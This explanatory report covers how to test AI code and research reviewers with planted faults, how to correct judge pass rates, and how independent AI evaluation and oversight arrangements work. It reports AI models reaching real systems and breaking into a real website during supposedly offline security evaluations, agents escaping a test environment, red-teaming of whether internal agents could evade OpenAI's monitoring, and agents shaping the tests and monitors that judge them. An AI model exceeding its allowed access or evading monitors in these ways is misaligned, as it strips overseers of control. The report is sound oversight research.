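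None of these experiments tested the two-stage order, and the second stage brings back some of the risk that the first avoids. If the team keeps the findings from both stages, a person can see what the explanation changed. The team can also restrict the second stage to questions of intent, such as why the agent replaced the function. If a test fails on 9c07, the explanation can't change its status to "met".

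## How to test whether a reviewer really checks

A team can follow every step of a review procedure and still have a reviewer that approves whatever it receives. The team can test for this by giving the reviewer work with known errors, called planted faults, and counting how often the reviewer approves it.

Software engineers have long tested their tests in this way. In mutation testing, a program makes small changes to working code and records whether any test then fails. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a project whose operator recreated earlier failures and confirmed that the matching checks detected them. Several of the project's backup monitors had checked only that intermediate steps took place, not that a usable backup existed. Removing a backup while leaving those steps in place would reveal this flaw.

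### What to plant

For the bug fix, the developer starts from a patch known to be correct and makes one change at a time.

| Planted fault | What the reviewer has to do to find it |
|---|---|
| The bug returns for one unusual input | Try inputs the agent did not choose |
| One of the 212 tests is missing | Compare the suite with the original |
| The code needs a library upgrade that the project doesn't record | Build it in a clean container |
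| The test log comes from an earlier version | Compare the hashes, or run the tests |
| The code is sound, but the message claims an 18% speedup that doesn't exist | Time both versions |
| The code is sound, but the message claims a new test for the night the clocks go back | Look for the test |

The last two rows are false claims about sound work. A reviewer that reads code well but copies its other findings from the agent's message could find the first three faults and miss these two. The reviewer should reject the claim even if the code deserves approval.

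The reviewer also has to receive unchanged patches, because a reviewer that rejects everything finds every planted fault. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tests a system that withholds doubtful answers to database questions. The researchers planted 480 errors of eight kinds in correct answers. For the kinds that a language model had to detect, the system withheld 70% to 90% of the faulty answers. But it had also withheld about a third to two-fifths of the same answers before the researchers changed them, so part of its success came from general strictness.

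Before using a planted fault, the developer runs a hidden test to confirm that it breaks something, and removes any label, comment or file date that could reveal that it was planted. The faulty patches then go through the normal queue among ordinary work. A program the reviewer cannot access keeps the list of faulty patches and blocks the merge if the reviewer approves one.

A reviewer can reject a faulty patch for the wrong reason, so counting approvals isn't quite enough. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), a judge returned 415 correct verdicts on 447 packets of research evidence, but identified only 307 of the 484 faults planted in them. A reviewer can also notice a fault and not report it. The AI reviewer of scientific papers in *ProReviewer* (2026) reported 27% of planted errors, and its working log contained some of the errors it left out. The developer therefore records whether the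 reviewer noticed the fault, whether it reported the fault, and whether the verdict changed.

### How many planted faults are enough

If a reviewer misses a share $p$ of faults, the chance that it finds all of $n$ independent ones is $(1-p)^n$. With a miss rate of 5% and 59 planted faults, that chance is $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%. If a reviewer finds all 59, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that it misses at most about 5% of such faults. If it misses one, the developer needs 93 planted faults in total for the same bound.

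Smaller tests give much looser bounds. If a reviewer misses none of ten faults, the upper bound on the miss rate is 26%. If the reviewer misses none of 60 faults spread evenly over the six rows of the table, the bound is about 5% for that mixture but still 26% for each row, because each row has only ten faults.

The calculation assumes that each planted fault is a new test of the reviewer. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a large language model searched for planted flaws in 24 medical prediction models, three times each. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each prediction model always agreed, so the repeat runs added no information, and the researchers calculated the 95% interval for the detection rate (80% to 99%) from 24 cases instead of 72. The one flaw that the language model missed was the smallest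 of its kind.

The bound also applies only to faults like those planted. A reviewer that finds 59 deleted tests has shown that it compares test suites, but it might still miss a misread requirement. Even with a varied set of faults, the reviewer's score depends on how obvious they are. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that detection of errors planted in scientific papers generally rose with their severity, so a tester can raise a reviewer's score by planting cruder errors.

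The kind of fault matters as much as its severity. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* also tested the Stanford Agentic Reviewer on astrophysics papers, where it found about half of the numerical and mathematical errors but only 9% of the faulty citations. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a benchmark's grader caught 91% of the faults planted in the work of medical agents, but it accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a necessary laboratory check. The same fault occurred naturally in 9 of the 587 unmodified runs that the grader accepted. In those 9, the agent had correctly ordered nothing but never retrieved the result that justified this.

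Omissions are also hard to notice in documents. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. In each of the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A set of planted faults should therefore include steps that the agent never took and facts that it left out.

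Planted faults can also be easier to find than natural ones. The database system withheld 70% to 90% of the planted errors in the model-checked categories, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers its model produced itself. So a low score on planted faults is good evidence that a reviewer doesn't check, while a high score is weaker evidence that it does.

### Small faults in the work of research agents

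*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, May 2026) introduced REFLECT, a benchmark that tests judges on the work of research agents, which search for information and write reports with citations. The researchers copied existing runs and reports and had a language model insert one fault into each copy. Two people then checked that the fault was present in the copy and absent from the original. This gave 140 pairs with a fault in the reasoning, 132 in the use of tools and 200 in the final report.

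A judge scored the two versions separately and succeeded if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The best results were:

| Where the fault is | Best judge | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Use of tools | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Final report | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

These scores don't mean the judges did no better than a coin toss, because a tie counts as a failure, and judges that rate work on a short scale often give two nearly identical texts the same score. The judges also had to rate overall quality, so one may have detected a fault without lowering its rating. But if a company approves every report above a certain score, a fault that doesn't change the score won't prevent approval.

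Unsupported claims were among the hardest faults to detect. When the agent had used the wrong tool, GPT-5.4 gave the original a higher score in 90.9% of cases, although there were only 11 such pairs. When the agent had made a claim that its sources didn't support, the best judge did so in 51.9% of cases. No judge got above 38.0% on pairs where the agent had invented evidence or left out relevant evidence in its reasoning.

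Judging one step or passage at a time helped. GPT-5.4's score on reasoning faults rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24.1% to 55.4%. Some of the gain probably comes from putting the altered passage directly in front of the judge, which nobody can do when the fault's location is unknown. Judges sometimes detected faults that depended on the whole text, such as drifting off topic, more easily when they saw everything at once.

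### A result that its author withdrew

Few teams have 59 different planted faults, and running a smaller set several times can produce a false finding. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026), a single-author preprint, shows how. It compared four ways of using AI to review code. Each method ran 24 times, three times on each of eight files with a planted defect.

A method that went over the code once found the defect in 14 of its 24 runs, and one that went over it twice found it in 22 of 24. The runs were not independent. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and method, the three runs either all found the defect or all missed it. Chance would produce such a large difference only 1.7% of the time if the runs were independent, so that figure is not reliable here.

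A fair test therefore compares the methods file by file. The second method did better on five files, equally well on three, and worse on none. If the methods were equally good, all five differences would favor the same method 6.25% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. The same correction raised the figure for a comparison with an outside tool from 1.9% to 10.9%. Kwon therefore withdrew the claim that any method had done better than another.

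Two of the methods began with an identical first pass, yet that pass found the defect in 15 of 24 runs for one method and 20 of 24 for the other. The second pass found it in only three more runs for the first method and two more for the second, all on the same file. More runs on these eight files would not show which method is better. Kwon estimates that this would take 12 to 25 files, depending on how often the better method wins, even if it never loses on any file.

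Kwon also examines what a reviewer discards. Suppose a reviewer makes ten findings, eight of them real, and a filter then removes four, including two real ones. All six remaining findings are real, so precision has risen from 80% to 100%, but two real faults have been lost and aren't counted in any statistic. Kwon's system therefore doesn't count a review as complete until it has reopened and audited the findings it dropped. A team testing a reviewer that filters its findings should look for the planted faults both before and after the filter.

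The test's scoring can also be wrong. Kwon used a language model to decide whether each finding was true, and checked that model by giving it 12 true findings and 12 others made false by small changes, such as moving a fault to another place in the code. The model rejected all the false findings, accepted 11 of the true ones and gave no verdict on the other.

The model caught all 12 planted errors, which is reassuring but still compatible with a miss rate of 22%. Six of the false findings were statements that the code was correct, so the model could have rejected them because they didn't report a defect. In the first version of this test, the labels revealed which findings were false. Kwon noticed this before scoring, threw that version out, and used neutral labels in random order.

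### Correcting a pass rate for the reviewer's errors

Once a team knows how often its reviewer errs, it can estimate how much of the agent's work is really correct. Let $p$ be the share of work that is correct, $a$ the share of correct work that the reviewer approves (its true acceptance rate) and $f$ its false acceptance rate. The share it approves overall is

$$q = a\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

and solving for $p$ gives

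$$p = \frac{q - f}{a - f}$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges.

Suppose the reviewer approves 70% of an agent's patches, including 95% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Then $0.30/0.55$, or 54.5%, of the patches are correct. Out of 1,000 patches, about 545 are correct, and the reviewer approves 518 of those and 182 of the 455 wrong ones.

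If false acceptance has risen to 50% without anyone noticing, the same 70% pass rate means only $0.20/0.45$, or 44.4%, of the patches are correct. Someone who sees only the pass rate cannot tell the two situations apart.

The error rates have to come from a calibration set, a sample of work that both the reviewer and an independent reference have judged. Planted errors are no substitute, because natural errors can be harder to find. The database team's system let through 10% to 30% of planted errors but more than half of natural ones, so the planted-error results would have given too low a value for $f$, the false acceptance rate.

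A small calibration set can produce impossible estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a film catalogue, with one of the two error rates estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls for confidence intervals, which most such evaluations omit.

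*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the reviewer barely separates correct from wrong work. The formula divides by $a - f$. An error of two points in the observed pass rate moves the result by 3.6 points if this difference is 0.55, and by ten points if it is 0.20.

### When the author agent changes and the reviewer doesn't

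A team might calibrate its reviewer once and keep using the same numbers as long as the reviewer doesn't change. Li, whose randomised test of closing messages found no detectable effect on false acceptance, also investigated whether this is safe. The main dataset is 35 public submissions of mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent that people have run with many models. Each submission attempted the same 250 software issues, and the share solved ranged from 20.0% to 77.6%, according to the benchmark's tests.

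On the same issues, the judges approved failed patches from the more successful half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed patches from the other half. They also approved correct patches from the better agents more often, but the increase was smaller, so they were worse at telling correct patches from failed ones when the agent was more capable. Li found the same pattern in eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, on the same issues.

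Li did not establish the cause of this correlation. The agents' closing messages can't explain it, because here the judges saw only the issue and the patch. A reviewer that runs code might behave differently.

The reference tests are imperfect too. A separate model, GPT-5.5, reviewed a sample of patches with access to the official fix. Its verdict differed from the test result on 23% of the patches that failed the tests but were accepted by most judges, and on 49% of those that passed but were rejected by most judges. Some of the apparent judging errors may therefore be errors in the tests. Such differences were no more common among the stronger agents' failed patches, so faulty tests probably don't explain the trend. But GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and no human has yet checked the sample.

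The trend matters when a company decides whether to release a new version of its agent. Suppose the old and new versions both get 44.4% of their patches right, but false acceptance is 40% for the old one and 50% for the new one. The judge approves 64.4% of the old version's patches and 70% of the new version's, an apparent gain of 5.6 points. Correcting the new figure with the old version's error rates gives 54.5%, which is 10.1 points above the true rate, because the correction divides the 5.6-point error by 0.55 instead of removing it.

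Li measured this effect on 20 pairs of successive versions, with three judges. The table shows the average error in the difference between two versions, before and after correction with the old version's error rates.

| Judge | False acceptance, lowest to highest agent | Error without correction | Error with old calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.5% to 95.0% | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
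| GPT-5 mini | 9.5% to 90.0% | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.0% to 69.0% | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |

Across all three judges, the correction increased the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and it increased the error in 59 of 60 comparisons. These judges separated good from bad patches so weakly that the correction divided by a number between about 0.2 and 0.4. Some of the increase is ordinary sampling error, magnified by this division. In simulations where the judges treated all versions alike, the old calibration still increased the error by a factor of 1.7, but the actual factor was 5.2.

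Without correction, the judges ranked the 35 agents fairly well but were too confident about close comparisons. In 8 of the 60 comparisons, their verdicts showed a clear improvement where the tests could not establish one. For example, one upgrade of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the share of working patches by 0.4 points, while GPT-6 Sol's verdicts showed a gain of 9.6 points.

In a smaller study of customer-service agents, GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o 17.8 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on retail tasks, although GPT-4o had done 9.0 points worse according to the final state of the database. The written policy forbids agents to call a tool and answer the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, and GPT-6 Sol mentioned this in nearly a third of its rationales for rejecting conversations in which Claude had succeeded. The benchmark does not count violations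 of this rule, so GPT-6 Sol was applying a stricter standard. The company has to decide which standard it wants before it can call either the judge or the benchmark wrong.

Many teams watch for such problems by having the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of old, labelled work. This detects changes in the judge, but it can't detect errors the judge makes on a new agent's work, because the set contains none of it.

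A more reliable method is a paired audit. The team picks tasks at random, obtains the reference outcome for both versions of the agent on each task, and calculates the difference. It can then use the judge's verdicts on all the tasks to refine the estimate. In Li's simulations with 80 audited tasks, this narrowed the 95% interval only from 14.9 to 14.2 points. The judge adds little because the two versions usually get the same result on a task. Only tasks where their results differ show which version is better, and the judges were less accurate than usual on those tasks.

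### A sampling plan for audits

A team can also audit the reviewer on ordinary work. It takes a random sample, uses people or test runs to establish the reference outcome for each item, and compares those outcomes with the reviewer's verdicts. The sample has to include work the reviewer rejected, because otherwise the team can't estimate how much of the wrong work the reviewer caught.

Suppose an agent submits 1,000 patches in a month, and the reviewer approves 700 and rejects 300. The team audits 100 of the approved patches and 60 of the rejected ones.

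| | Audited | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in the whole month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (700) | 100 | 20 | 140 |
| Rejected (300) | 60 | 48 | 240 |

The reviewer approved 140 of an estimated 380 wrong patches, so its false acceptance rate is about 37%. Dividing the sample's 20 wrong approvals by its 68 wrong patches would give 29%, which is too low because the team audited a larger share of the rejected patches. The reviewer approved 560 of the 620 correct patches, or 90%.

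The plan has six steps:

1. Choose the patches by lot after the reviewer has given its verdicts, separately from the approved and the rejected ones. If the team also wants to inspect suspicious or high-risk cases, it keeps them out of the estimate.
2. Get the reference outcome from a source the reviewer didn't use. For the bug fix, this means hidden tests in a clean container, and an engineer for whatever the tests don't cover. Expert time is the main expense. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a reference label cost about 16 times as much as a judge's score.
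3. Hide the reviewer's verdict from the auditor. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed it, which pulls people towards agreement. A second person judges part of the sample independently, and the team examines every disagreement between people and tests, since either can be wrong.
4. Set the sample size by the precision the decision needs. With 20 wrong patches among 100 audited approvals, the 95% interval for the share of approved work that is wrong runs from about 13% to 29%. With 80 among 400, it runs from about 16% to 24%.
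5. To compare two versions of the agent, audit both on the same random tasks. Li treats 40 tasks as a rough minimum, but close comparisons need far more. Suppose the versions differ in outcome on a quarter of the tasks and by five points overall. Having an 80% chance of detecting this takes 217 audited tasks from a pool of 300, or 202 with help from a fairly informative judge. To show that the difference would also hold on future tasks, the team would need 778, or 613 with the judge.
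6. Repeat the audit when the author agent, the reviewer, its instructions or the type of work changes. Planted faults can run continuously between audits, because their answers are known in advance and they cost little to score.

For the first audit, the team could check only whether the reviewer's record for each of the 100 approved patches contains a test run on the submitted version. A program can do this in a few minutes, without an expert. If 30 of the patches have no such run on record, the team knows that the reviewer approved them without the evidence it was supposed to collect, even if all 30 work.

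## When a developer grades its own systems

Suppose the company that sells the bug-fixing agent also audits its patches. The auditors run hidden tests in clean containers and never see the reviewer's verdicts. The first 100 patches they check give only a rough estimate of how much approved work is wrong, so they ask to check 400. But the next version of the agent is due in two weeks, the product manager won't pay for the extra engineering time, and the company announces the reviewer's pass rate instead. Each check was sound, but the people who wanted a good result decided how many to run and what to publish.

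### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Engineers who build critical systems faced this problem long before AI agents existed. IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying systems, software and hardware, distinguishes three kinds of independence.

| Kind | What it requires | What it would mean for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Reviewers who took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools | People outside the agent's team design the tests and choose the reviewing models |
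| Managerial | A separate organisation that decides what to examine and how, and reports its findings without the developers' approval | Reviewers choose which models and logs to inspect, and can publish bad results |
| Financial | A review budget that the developers don't control | The team releasing the agent cannot cut the review short by withholding money, staff or computing time |

The auditors of the bug-fixing agent had technical independence but neither of the other two. An outside firm can have the opposite problem if it controls its own staff and budget but relies on test software that the developer wrote.

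IEEE 1012 allows reviewers to share some tools with the developers, such as compilers, if they first test those tools for errors that could hide faults in the system. NASA applies all three kinds of independence to the organisation that verifies software for its most critical missions. The agency's safety office oversees that organisation, which keeps it outside the projects it examines.

Technical independence is especially hard for an AI developer to arrange. The most capable reviewer available may be the developer's own newest model, and outsiders can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access.

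### When a company's models rate its own progress

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which the research group Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

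Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, based on evidence from internal records such as Slack messages. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

Anthropic chose the measure, supplied the records, ran the rating models and published the result. The rating models are closely related to the model they rate, and Claude may have written some of the records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there are no standard methods.

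A small bias at the border between AL3 and AL4 could matter a good deal. Suppose 90% of the work belongs at AL3 or above, and the rater's only mistake is to grade a tenth of the AL3 work as AL4. A reported 26% would then correspond to a true figure of about 19%.

The same bias can't easily explain the increase since February. A rater that overrated a tenth of the AL3 work would have reported more than 1% in February too, unless Claude was doing very little AL3 work then. But a rater can become more generous as an agent improves, as Li found when models judged patches. To test for this, outsiders could rate a random sample of records from both months without seeing the models' ratings.

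Some measures don't depend on such judgements. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes indicators that include capital's share of spending on AI research. A company's accounts can show whether money is moving from salaries to computing, but not whether the computing did useful research.

METR has examined a related claim about how quickly Anthropic's models are improving. From August 12 to October 29, its researchers had access to data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

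In informal polls on Slack, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because employees answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. The outside review was useful even without a new experiment.

Anthropic's index of benchmark results gave an acceleration of 1.9 times, close to METR's estimate. METR worked from Anthropic's data and used that index, so the two figures are not independent. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement.

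### How an agent's work becomes the standard for later reviews

A developer that uses agents to write its own software depends on people to review the agents' changes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses how such review can weaken even when everyone follows the procedure. The researchers, from Oxford, the organisation SaferAI and elsewhere, built a composite description of an AI developer from public documents and applied to it methods that other industries use to find hazards. Their workshop paper identifies ways review could fail but doesn't measure how often it does.

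When an agent submits its code together with its reasons, a human reviewer reads the reasons before or alongside the code. The reviewer then tends to confirm that the code does what the agent intended instead of working out what the code should do. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

This differs from approval based only on the agent's account, because the reviewer does examine the work. In the bug-fix example, the agent might explain that the program crashed when a date was missing and that it has added a check for missing dates. The explanation is true, but it leads the reviewer to look only for that check, so the reviewer confirms that it works and approves the patch without thinking about the night the clocks go back.

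It is still unclear how strong this effect is among people who review agents' code. Li's null result for closing messages came from model judges, so it doesn't show how people would respond. A company could find out by randomly assigning some reviewers to get the explanation at the start and others to get it only after they have recorded their findings.

A slower process can change what reviewers regard as correct. An agent writes code and tests, a reviewer approves them, and they become part of the shared codebase. The next agent reads that codebase to learn the project's conventions, and reviewers compare new code with it.

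Suppose an agent writes a scheduling function that treats every day as 24 hours long, along with tests that expect this, and other agents copy the approach. A few months later, someone submits a correct function that gives the day on which the clocks go back 25 hours. By then the original mistake has become the standard, so the correct function fails the existing tests and looks out of place beside the rest of the code, and a reviewer may well reject it.

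The problem is worse if the shared code includes the software that evaluates or monitors the agents, since the agents then help set the criteria for judging them. Agents' changes to tests may also get little scrutiny. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found this in projects that merge some changes unreviewed.

Separate controls can also weaken together. At the composite developer, the same policies govern what agents may do, how people review the agents' code and what triggers an alert. Staff under pressure to work faster might grant more exceptions, remove alerts that never caught anything, and leave the number of reviewers unchanged as the number of changes grows. Each decision can be reasonable, but together they amount to a common-cause failure in the organisation. Monitoring may not make up for weaker review, because a monitor that examines sessions after they end can trigger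 an alert after the code has been merged.

The volume of work adds to this pressure. Mint reports that Anthropic's offline monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and that about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person. The models doing the sorting therefore largely determine which transcripts people see, though 50 isn't necessarily too few.

Managerial independence would give someone outside the product teams the authority to tighten the controls again. In the public frameworks, Carlucci and colleagues found a named role that could expand a model's deployment but none that could reduce it. Companies may have such a role without disclosing it.

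The analysis has other limits. The method that produced the patterns described here is meant for observing people at work, but the researchers had only descriptions of how the work should happen. A language model also suggested some of the candidate patterns. The results are therefore best used as a list of things to check. A company could track how many agent-written changes each reviewer handles, review a sample of past approvals again, and count how many exceptions to its rules are still in force.

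### Several companies, one faulty scenario

Hiring an outside tester removes some of these dependencies, but the tester's other customers may depend on the same test environment.

In summer 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems while working with a third party's test environment. OpenAI disclosed a similar case from an evaluation with Irregular, a company that tests AI models. The model had been told it had no internet access, but the test environment was connected. The target's invented name happened to match a real web address, and the model broke into the real site.

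According to a commentary in SC Media, Irregular later said that the incidents its customers had publicly disclosed all resulted from the same fault in one evaluation scenario. This is the firm's account of its own failure. The break-in at Hugging Face had a different cause, since those agents escaped from an environment that OpenAI ran itself.

Someone who saw only the separate disclosures might have taken them as independent evidence about different developers' models. A less visible fault could be more misleading. If a scenario wrongly counted failed attacks as successes, every customer's model would look more dangerous than it was, and comparing the customers' results wouldn't reveal the error.

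The commentary recommends that testers keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment, its actual network settings and the model's configuration. A tester that finds a serious fault should tell every customer whose runs used the affected version, even if the fault appeared in someone else's test. An assurance that the environment is isolated would not help a customer identify which old results to discard.

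### Three weeks inside OpenAI

An evaluator with access to a company's internal systems can check claims that nobody could test from outside. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a pilot of this kind. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, each sent one employee to OpenAI. The two examined the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misaligned behaviour, to learn how much of the agents' activity it covered and whether an agent could disable or evade it.

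The external evaluators had access to OpenAI's codebase, the monitors' instructions and settings, and internal documentation. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and OpenAI had the right to remove sensitive information from it. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

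The pilot gave the evaluators considerable technical independence, because they could read the code instead of relying on a description of it. Their managerial independence was much weaker, since OpenAI had the final say over what they published.

OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this. They also assessed the monitoring system as it stood on July 21, when OpenAI was already changing it. A patched system is a new version, just as 9c07 was a new version of the rejected patch a41f. The pilot is therefore good evidence that outsiders can find faults the company missed, but it doesn't show whether the repaired system is reliable.

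### Confidentiality, money and expertise

AI companies have reasons for limiting outside review. The Straits Times reports that they worry evaluators could take trade secrets to competitors. After METR published its study of Anthropic's progress, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the study's extensive redactions. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what was driving Anthropic's acceleration could help other developers go faster and so increase the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

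According to Infobae, METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so the public has to trust its judgement more than it should. Readers of the published report are therefore in much the same position as a reviewer who has only the agent's closing message.

When evidence must stay secret, evaluators can still explain how leaving it out affects their conclusions. METR's August report on the Hugging Face break-in, which beSpacific republished as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes. Newer agreements give evaluators the right to make such disclosures. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it would work inside OpenAI and could publicly explain the conditions and limits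 of its work.

The three arrangements compare as follows:

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three weeks | About 11 weeks | Four months |
| Subject | Monitoring of internal agents | Speed of AI progress | Whether models subvert their developers' controls |
| What the public gets | A broad summary | A heavily redacted report | Two planned reports |
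| Redactions | OpenAI can remove sensitive information, and the evaluators can't independently disclose this | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo's agreement also restricts what it can report from conversations with OpenAI staff. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Thezvi welcomes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, but objects that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

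Carlucci and colleagues suggest giving summary figures to the public and full operational data to a designated auditor who must keep it confidential. This addresses much of the companies' concern about competitors. The public must still trust the auditor, so it matters a great deal who chooses and pays that auditor.

Financial independence is difficult to achieve. Anthropic announced in September that the consulting firm Accenture would provide embedded evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* points out that the two companies also have a business relationship in which Accenture promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. Their press releases did not address the potential conflict of interest. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organisations, which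 would make it less dependent on any one of them.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work at them.

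Such ties don't necessarily determine a reviewer's conclusions. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. In its original review, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this argument. METR later published an updated review and kept the original available, with an appendix explaining the differences. One critical review can't rule out subtler influence, such as on the choice of questions, but it shows that METR was willing to disagree in public.

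Excluding everyone with ties to the industry would probably rule out many qualified reviewers. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. A reviewer with no ties but little knowledge of how these systems work could easily miss important faults, so it may be better to disclose the ties and add reviewers whose ties are different.

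Lack of time can undo the benefits of both independence and expertise. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for such evaluations, states that at least 20 are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power and wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

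Current commitments leave much of this to the companies. In September 2026, six of them signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but doesn't require them, according to NPR. AEF-1 calls for evaluators to disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Outsiders learned through this disclosure that SecureBio had four days instead of twenty, but disclosure could not give it more time.
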